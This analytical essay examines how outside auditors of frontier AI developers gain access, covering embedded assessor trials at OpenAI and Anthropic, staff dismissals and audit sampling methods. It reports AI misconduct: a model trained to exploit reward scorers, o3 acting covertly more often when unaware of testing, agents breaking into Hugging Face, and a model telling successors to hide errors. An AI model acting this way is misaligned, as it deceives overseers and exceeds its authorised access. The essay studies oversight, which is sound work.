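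The most direct experiment comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

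The result is striking, but the experiment was very small. If exactly one of four equally able teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team by luck alone. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more or help a developer who would rather share one than the other.

More recent evidence concerns models that notice they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI that measured how often the model o3 acted covertly. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who couldn't edit the reasoning would have reported only the 13.2%, little more than half the rate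 with those passages removed. Deleting text might have raised the rate by disturbing the model in some other way, but this is less likely because inserting the passages lowered it.

Reading the chain of thought isn't enough to find every case of test awareness. Anthropic studied its model Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with a rate of 0.8% for mentions of a test in the model's reasoning. Nobody knows the true rate, so the tools may overcount or undercount. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

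This work is evidence that some findings require deep access to the model. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders with a few weeks would reach them, because Anthropic's own staff did the work. On open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers have used white-box attacks to uncover dangerous behaviour that prompting missed. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

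### What assessors ask for

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, raw chains of thought, activations, all relevant tools, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards when they assess whether humans could lose control of it. Apollo also wants them to have any in-house method the developer has for making tests seem real to the model. It proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo makes its money from evaluations and wrote the post with AVERI, so neither is a neutral party. But its requests follow closely from the experiments it cites.

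Parity has the advantage of making the company responsible for explaining itself. Its weakness is that a developer who never looks inside its own models would not have to let outsiders do so, so Apollo also needs the minimum list. Parity also works better for auditing models than for auditing governance. An auditor checking the decision to release a model needs to see the minutes of the meeting that approved it, but the people who test the model may never see them.

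METR's requests cover more of the company's conduct. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, METR listed what investigators of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts or reconstructing the environments, and interviewing staff. One purpose is to find out whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fix would address the cause. METR admitted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

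In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about limits on access. It has also proposed alignment assessments that would broadly survey misalignment, meaning cases where models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI agreed to a first phase covering its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal.

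### Which reasons justify a refusal

Information that a developer has good reason not to publish may still be suitable to share with an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things too sensitive to publish, and gives that as a reason to show them to evaluators instead. A developer that wants auditors to rule out hidden training runs has to find a safe way to show them this information.

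Theft is the most serious worry, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys to public models, and attackers later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes precautions it already takes, including using codenames for unreleased models even in private conversation and keeping a separate copy of its code for each evaluation that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

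Auditors can also work on the company's premises and hardware, with accounts that expire and a log of every file they open. If the company's own evaluators see the same material in that setting, the risk of theft justifies vetting the auditors and keeping the data in the building, but it is a weak reason to refuse them access altogether. Log-probabilities pose a similar risk, because a skilled analyst can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. The company can let auditors use them without letting them take large quantities off the premises.

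Auditors can remember trade secrets even if they only view them in a secure room. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This risk can justify withholding trade secrets that aren't relevant to any claim being audited. For example, METR's access at Anthropic excludes model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Most claims about a model's behaviour don't depend on its architecture. Architecture does matter if auditors want to estimate the size of a training run from the model's parameter count, but they could use hardware logs instead. If a secret is relevant to a claim, the company could show it to one member of the audit team who agrees not to work for a rival for a time.

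METR can't see customer data or legally privileged documents at Anthropic. Privacy law restricts who may read customers' conversations, but auditors can often write a search, have the company run it, and receive counts or anonymised extracts. They should then list as a trust assumption that the company ran the search properly. Privilege is a stronger ground for refusal, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to one outsider may have to show it to opponents in court. But privilege covers only the advice, not the facts of an incident, even if someone also described those facts to a lawyer. The company should list the documents it withholds so that auditors can see how many there are.

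Export controls can limit which auditors a company may admit. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. In that case, the company needs a licence or a different auditor, but export controls don't justify refusing every auditor.

Audits take staff time, and the engineers who could answer auditors' questions are busiest in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard terms that don't have to be renegotiated for each audit. A staff shortage can justify a later start or a smaller scope, but a company that cites it as the reason for never opening its records should drop the claim that depends on them.

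### The least access for each claim

In the table below, "experiment" means that researchers have seen findings change when they had this access or used methods that require it. "Judgement" means the entry rests on argument or on what assessors request. All the experimental entries concern models. Nobody has had several teams audit the same company with different sets of records, although a trial with planted discrepancies could do this cheaply. One team might get only the formal records, and another might also get messages and interviews.

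| Claim | Least access that supports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The released product refuses common harmful requests | Queries to the product as customers use it | Judgement |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Helpful-only version with filters off, chain of thought, fine-tuning, at least 20 working days | Experiment for fine-tuning, on open models; judgement for the rest |
| The model behaves as well in real use as in tests | Ability to edit its reasoning or suppress its internal signs of test awareness | Experiment, on a few models |
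| The model has no hidden objective | Activations and training data | Experiment, with four teams; unclear whether both are necessary |
| The filters withstand a determined attacker | Filter responses, thresholds and a description of the design | Judgement |
| The company removed dangerous material from the training data | Searches of the data, and records of the filtering | Judgement |
| The company has found and fixed the cause of an incident | All the models involved, saved versions from training, full transcripts, interviews | Judgement |
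| Every large training run on the company's list had a proper review | Dated review and launch records, change logs, private interviews | Judgement |
| There was no large training run missing from the list | Records of computing power for the whole company | Judgement |

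## Auditors working inside the company: the trials of 2026

Much of this evidence never leaves the developer's buildings, so auditors have to examine it there. An embedded assessor is an outside auditor who works inside the company for weeks or longer, typically in its office, with a company laptop and an account on its systems. She still reports to her own organisation, which draws its own conclusions.

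The main advantage of working inside the company is that an assessor can follow up on an answer the same day. Suppose a training log shows that engineers went back to an earlier version of the model. An outside auditor would have to write to the company, and might learn a week later that the explanation is in a document she hadn't known to request. An embedded assessor can search for the document or ask one of the engineers. She also learns which records exist, what staff call them and who keeps them, so she is less likely to miss relevant ones.

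All of this depends on how freely the auditor can move around the company. If the company decides in advance which files she can open and which people she can meet, she learns little that it couldn't have sent to her own office.

Nuclear and bank supervisors have used embedded inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Section 50.70 of its regulations requires the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identity and safety checks. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

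Bank supervision shows that auditors can work inside a company and still miss serious problems. In 2012, about 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, were working at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's investment offices lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data on this office out of routine reports, and that the examiners hadn't noticed it was missing.

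Both kinds of inspector work for regulators that can demand records and punish a refusal, whereas the AI assessors of 2026 came at the invitation of the company, which also decided how long they could stay.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In one of the earliest trials, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two came from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

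They had far too much to read in that time. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have a total of 144 hours. If they had done nothing but read the board, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

The researchers therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged in their report that agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". When an agent flags a message as important, a researcher can read it and judge for herself, but if the agent reports that 10,000 other messages contain nothing of interest, she would have to read them all to confirm it. The researchers' findings are therefore more reliable than any impression that they found everything.

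A confident but wrong summary could also change an audit's findings about motive. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Reaching a judgement like this requires weighing many messages that support different conclusions.

Future investigators could measure this weakness by carefully reading a random sample of 200 messages that the AI agents had dismissed. At two minutes each, this would take less than seven hours. If none of the 200 mattered, the investigators could say with 95% confidence that the agents had wrongly dismissed fewer than about 1.5% of the messages. Out of 70,000 messages, though, that could still be about 1,000 important ones.

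Greenblatt conceded, as Mother Jones reports, that researchers still lack good ways to follow what a large group of cooperating agents is doing and trying to achieve. More days on site would have helped with the reading, but time alone won't solve this problem, because an auditor can read every message the agents exchanged and still not know why the group acted as it did.

The investigation also covered only one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet, and the investigators could not have supported or refuted it by studying the records of one attack for six days.

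That same summer, METR and Redwood tried a longer arrangement, each sending a researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system. For three weeks they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Reuters reported that they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions address much of AI companies' worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. But an engineer may be less frank about a colleague's shortcut when an escort from the company is listening.

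### The pledges of September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access", as thezvi recounts.

Neither phrase is very precise, since a payroll clerk and a head of research are both employees but see very different things. METR offered a more exact standard in October, when it wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". Its examples were training code and the company's simulation tools. People can use this standard to check whether a company has kept its promise by finding the employee whose job is closest to the assessor's and comparing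 what each can open and whom each can talk to.

OpenAI was slow to specify the terms of the pledge. Ten days after making it, OpenAI said that outside groups would be able to assess models during training as well as before launch. It named no partner and set no terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said that they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives had signed in late September. OpenAI said it had agreed there to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Assessors can do this work with much less access than an employee has. thezvi noted that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it.

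### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Two of them described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these accounts. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

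| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** (six people, four months) | Four claims: training did not encourage subversion; strong tests do not bring it out; models have not attempted it during internal use; the reasoning behind it would be detectable | In the first stage: selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, selected researchers |
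| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records for the run |
| **Transluce** (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
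| **Goodfire** | Model internals, to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. Its interest in a model's successors comes from an incident during OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

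The four claims need different kinds of evidence. Assessors can investigate the first by looking at what the training rewarded. The second covers every test that a skilled attacker might think of, so Apollo can report only that its own serious attempts failed. The third is about OpenAI's history, so any answer can be only as reliable as the company's records of what its models did internally. That answer also depends on the fourth claim, because clean transcripts are reassuring only if subversive reasoning would have been visible in them.

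METR has a smaller subject but more freedom to set its own priorities and to change its searches and experiments as it learns more, so it may find a failure that nobody had thought to list. But it can't apply a conclusion about this run to the others, and OpenAI may have watched the largest run most closely. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but they haven't settled its scope.

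Transluce is studying the tests themselves. If OpenAI's tests for deception miss obvious cases, every safety argument that relies on them gets weaker, so six weeks of work could affect conclusions about many models. Transluce will also be able to run some of its own tests on the models it has access to and compare the results with OpenAI's.

Goodfire's work is harder to classify as an audit. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. Goodfire may still find problems that the other three assessors miss, because it specialises in reading model internals. But outsiders have less reason to rely on work meant primarily to help OpenAI improve its models.

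None of the four will check how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft, or who can overrule a safety reviewer. The second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, would come closer, since Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release a model.

### How the assessors have to work

OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope before the work begins, which determines what the assessor can access. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, according to UA.News. An assessor who finds something outside the agreed scope can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. All the assessors could do this with almost no extra effort.

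OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would vet people before giving them access to unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use vetting to turn away a well-informed critic. The assessors could guard against this by publishing how many candidates OpenAI rejected and on what grounds.

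The assessors work on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's equipment. This keeps confidential information on site, but a company that runs the assessors' computers can usually see which files they open. If managers learn that an assessor has spent two days examining one training run, they know what the assessor will ask about. The company's security staff need the access logs in case of a leak, but the parties could agree that nobody from the teams under assessment may read them.

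The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations have to go on record. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

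This rule removes most of an embedded assessor's value to an employee with a concern. If an engineer who isn't on the list of approved contacts thinks her team skipped a review and asks to talk to an assessor, the assessor has to tell her employer. By contrast, the nuclear regulator's rule against announcing an inspector keeps the operator from preparing for the visit. Approved contacts can still be very useful for explaining a system or finding a file, but they are much less likely to volunteer a fact that management would rather keep quiet.

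None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their daily work. Those messages contain evidence, and they would also help assessors find out who disagreed with a decision and what else to ask for. A company has fair reasons to worry about handing over every private message its staff have written. It could instead open the channels where safety and training teams discuss the runs under assessment, or let assessors search for agreed terms and read the messages around each match.

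OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News, the company also agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce. Almost anything about how a frontier developer trains a model could count as intellectual property, and an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't tell whether the company is protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment. Someone who has seen the document would have to judge whether the reason for withholding it is valid.

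At OpenAI, that could be the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce first raises any dispute over access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at the company. If they can't resolve it, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version.

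This channel lets the assessor bypass the managers whose work is being assessed, but disputes are still decided inside OpenAI. It also has to work fast, because a three-week dispute would use up half of a six-week trial. A deadline would help, such as a rule that the committee decides within three working days and the assessor gets extra time if it doesn't.

### What the critics say, and OpenAI's reply

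The sharpest criticism came from people who had believed Altman. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. This fits the announcement, which lists researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

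Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint, saying that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating this at all, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. The three may resent OpenAI for dismissing them, but they also know from working there what information an assessor would need.

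Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Varying the terms could help show which freedoms matter if the assessors were all studying the same question, but each is studying a different one. If Transluce finds more problems than METR, nobody will be able to tell whether the terms or the questions were responsible.

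Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list.

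Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but it doesn't answer the critics. She was describing how sensitive the material is, while they were complaining about how little of the company the assessors can explore. An auditor might see OpenAI's most secret model and still not know what its engineers said about it the day before. The strongest evidence for the critics' complaint comes from an assessor, Transluce, which wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had agreed to the terms and had no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they are.

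Some critics still think the phase is worthwhile. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's part extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards assessments with better scope and permissions. That view is fair for a trial, but less so if OpenAI presents the trial as fulfilling the September pledge.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el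 alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

The November announcements help show what the two men disagree about. Apollo Research wrote that its team would assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment with scoped rules of access". One training run doesn't cover all of that. But OpenAI's announcement divided the work into two stages and described Apollo's access only for the first. Apollo plans one report on what training encourages and a second on tests, internal use and detectability. If the first stage deals mainly with training, a single very large run might be a defensible place to start. It would be a poor basis for the whole assignment, because three of Apollo's four claims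 are about tests, internal use or whether anyone could detect the reasoning.

Both accounts could therefore be partly right, if Chen is describing the start of the work and Meinke is describing all the work OpenAI now intends. Even as a start, one run is less than the announcement suggests, since it promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong. A running list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce intends to publish, would settle most of these questions.

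Some of the coverage made the dispute harder to follow. EconoTimes wrote that Apollo is checking whether models might act against users, whereas OpenAI's announcement refers to models that work against their developers' intentions. These are different failures, because a model could help its users faithfully while weakening the monitoring that its developers rely on. EconoTimes also reported that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. That is consistent with Apollo's title, in which it describes the project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

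Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would disappoint OpenAI's customers after four months, but it would be a valuable trial result if Apollo can say which missing evidence prevented a conclusion, because developers and auditors would learn something about the minimum access needed for a claim of this kind. Apollo secured the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly, so OpenAI can't stop it from reporting that outcome.

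### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic chose METR as an outside evaluator and described its access as employee-level, except for model architecture, customer data and legally privileged documents.

The main difference from OpenAI's first phase is what the assessor can see by default. At OpenAI, she can see only what the parties have listed in writing, unless the company agrees to open more. Under a list of exceptions, she can see everything the company has not excluded. The second approach is much better for finding omissions, because an assessor with an employee's account can come across files that she would otherwise have to guess existed before she could ask for them. Readers can also judge a short list of exceptions for themselves. They may decide, for example, that a missing architecture diagram matters little to a claim about a model's behaviour.

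The default only works if Anthropic applies it day to day. An employee-level account is less useful if staff have moved sensitive discussions elsewhere or think that talking to METR will harm their careers. The private interviews and prompt publication that METR proposed in October would be good tests of Anthropic's arrangement too.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up the company's research. According to NPR, the finding that AI was significantly speeding up model development raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI systems that build more powerful ones without human help. Customers could not have tested the speedup from outside, because the models were doing the work inside the company.

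In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had put off its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. If Anthropic lets outside assessors in during that time, they could examine a new model before it starts to affect the company's work. But they would have only ten working days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators.

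### Which assurance level each trial approaches

Each of these trials draws conclusions about only a small part of a company, so none can reach AAL-2 or AAL-3 for the whole company, however good the work is. We can still ask what level their evidence would support if the same methods covered all of it.

The Hugging Face investigation comes closest to AAL-1. Its researchers had access to internal records that an ordinary AAL-1 auditor might not see, but they had six days instead of several weeks, and they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. The summer review of the monitoring system had more time and access to code, so it approached AAL-2 for that one safeguard.

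Transluce's assessment belongs at AAL-1. The raw reasoning, the internal model and the many transcripts are better evidence than that level usually involves, but OpenAI chose the models and the tests, and an AAL-2 auditor should be able to detect cherry-picking.

Apollo's assignment would approach AAL-2 if OpenAI gave it access to everything in the November announcements. Four months is long enough, and training records, monitoring logs and interviews are the right evidence. OpenAI's selection of the interviewees would still count against it. If Meinke's description of the scope is correct, the work would support at most an AAL-2 finding about one part of one model's training and roughly AAL-1 findings on the other three claims. Similarly, METR's evidence from its assessment at OpenAI could meet the AAL-2 standard for a single run but would support no conclusion about the rest.

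Goodfire doesn't fit on the scale, because its main readers are the researchers whose models it examines.

Of these trials, METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 across a whole company. AAL-3 would require the same kind of open-ended access, along with compute accounting. Anthropic has so far accepted the principle that evaluators should see its information about computing power. OpenAI's list of what assessors may use covers saved models, source code, data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff, but doesn't mention computing power.

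## Finding what the company has not shown

An embedded assessor with an employee's account may happen to find a file that nobody mentioned, but auditors who promise completeness need methods with a known chance of finding an omission. Brundage and colleagues list several that require no new technology: random samples of logs, comparisons of public with private documents, protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties. For the highest assurance levels, they add letting auditors choose whom to interview, inspecting at short notice, and treating unjustified refusals as evidence against the company.

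### Random samples and incomplete lists

Auditors can draw records at random and check each one against its supporting evidence. They have to draw the sample themselves, because the company could pick only clean records.

If a fraction f of the records is irregular, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one irregular record is therefore

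1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 1% and 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million records as on ten thousand.

Rare problems are much harder to find. At f = 0.1%, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a bad record, and the auditors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. If exactly one record in 10,000 is bad, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling can show that staff often skip reviews, but it will probably miss a single occasion when someone copied the model weights.

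Auditors also don't recognise every irregular record they look at. If they recognise half of them, the effective f falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of recognising at least one in 300 checks drops from 95% to 78%. A trial with planted discrepancies can measure the recognition rate.

More checks can't make up for an incomplete list. If a company leaves a training run off its list, auditors can check every entry and still have no chance of finding it, because f is zero on the list they were given. A company could even improve its audit results by taking its irregular runs off the list.

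Financial auditors deal with this by testing in both directions. They trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to check that the entries are real, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to check that nothing is missing. AI auditors can do the same with records kept for other purposes, such as power bills, purchase orders, cloud invoices and access badge logs. They draw a sample and look for a declared activity that explains each item. A power bill might show three weeks of heavy load at a data centre where the company declared no large run. Badge logs might show the training team in the building every night over a holiday. In the formula, f is now the share of these independent records that no declared activity explains.

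These records have gaps too. A power bill shows that the chips were busy but not what they were computing, which auditors have to establish through compute accounting. If the company rents its chips, the bill goes to somebody else, and engineers who work from home leave no badge record. Auditors should get copies directly from the supplier where they can, because a company that edits its list could also edit its copy of a bill.

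### Public statements and internal documents

To compare documents, auditors break the company's system cards, policies and official letters into single factual statements and look for the internal evidence behind each. They then list which statements the evidence supports, contradicts or shows to be misleading. For instance, a system card might report one test result when the internal file contains four.

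Members of Congress made a comparison like this from outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in October, saying that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned these warnings. Whether that was misleading depends on what the earlier letter asked, but an auditor with access to internal messages could have raised the question in August.

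Comparing the public and internal documents will not reveal a fact that both leave out. If a manager gave an instruction aloud and nobody wrote it down, auditors can learn of it only from people.

### Interviews that the auditors choose

Auditors should choose interviewees from a full staff list, speak to them separately, and ask each of them some of the same questions. This gives auditors contradictions to investigate and the names of records they hadn't heard of.

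Interviewing employees at random is unlikely to uncover a secret that few of them know. Suppose eight of a company's 2,000 employees know about an undeclared training run. If auditors interview 50 employees at random, they have about an 18% chance of interviewing at least one of the eight. If each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of mentioning the run when interviewed, the auditors' chance of hearing about it is only about 5%.

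Choosing interviewees by role works better. Someone has to schedule the jobs on the machines, so the auditors could interview the whole scheduling team, perhaps twelve people. If four of them know about the run and each would mention it with the same probability, the chance of hearing about it rises to 68%. This assumes they decide independently, which they won't if they have agreed on a story. Auditors should also talk to people who have left, who have less to lose at work but may have a grudge or be bound by an old confidentiality agreement.

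How well interviews work therefore depends heavily on whether staff feel safe speaking. If each person's chance of speaking falls from one in four to one in twenty, the 68% drops to 19%. OpenAI's rule that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with approved contacts would prevent many of these interviews.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). They were Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

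According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secret model designs to an outside researcher (Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt). Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

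Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the safety researchers OpenAI fired, say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three write that she had been helping with recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and had reported the sensitive message within minutes of opening it.

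The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three had campaigned inside the company against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what it was. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

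Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing a secret or a former employee's private affairs, as thezvi also acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers want to defend their reputations. But a company spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not approved and that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was one of them. The researchers' letter says the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way.

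Under either account, other staff can conclude that an employee can lose her job partly because of how she talked to an outside safety researcher, and that she may not know in advance what she is allowed to say. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, if an auditor hears no complaints at OpenAI, that is only weak evidence that staff have nothing to complain about.

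Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and a research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The approved contacts in November's agreements make the rules clearer, but they do so by allowing fewer conversations. A better rule for a trial would let any employee answer an auditor's questions through agreed channels and require a board committee to review any dismissal of someone who had recently done so.

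### What law and company policy protect

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

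Private auditors are not on that list of recipients, so an engineer who tells METR about a missing review may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. A data-centre technician who notices an undeclared run may not be in the protected group. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, but it may not cover this case, because leaving a run off a list for an invited auditor may not break any law.

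The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. The directive also allows a company to have an outside party run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint its auditor to do this, which would give staff a protected way to reach the auditor, at least for breaches of European law.

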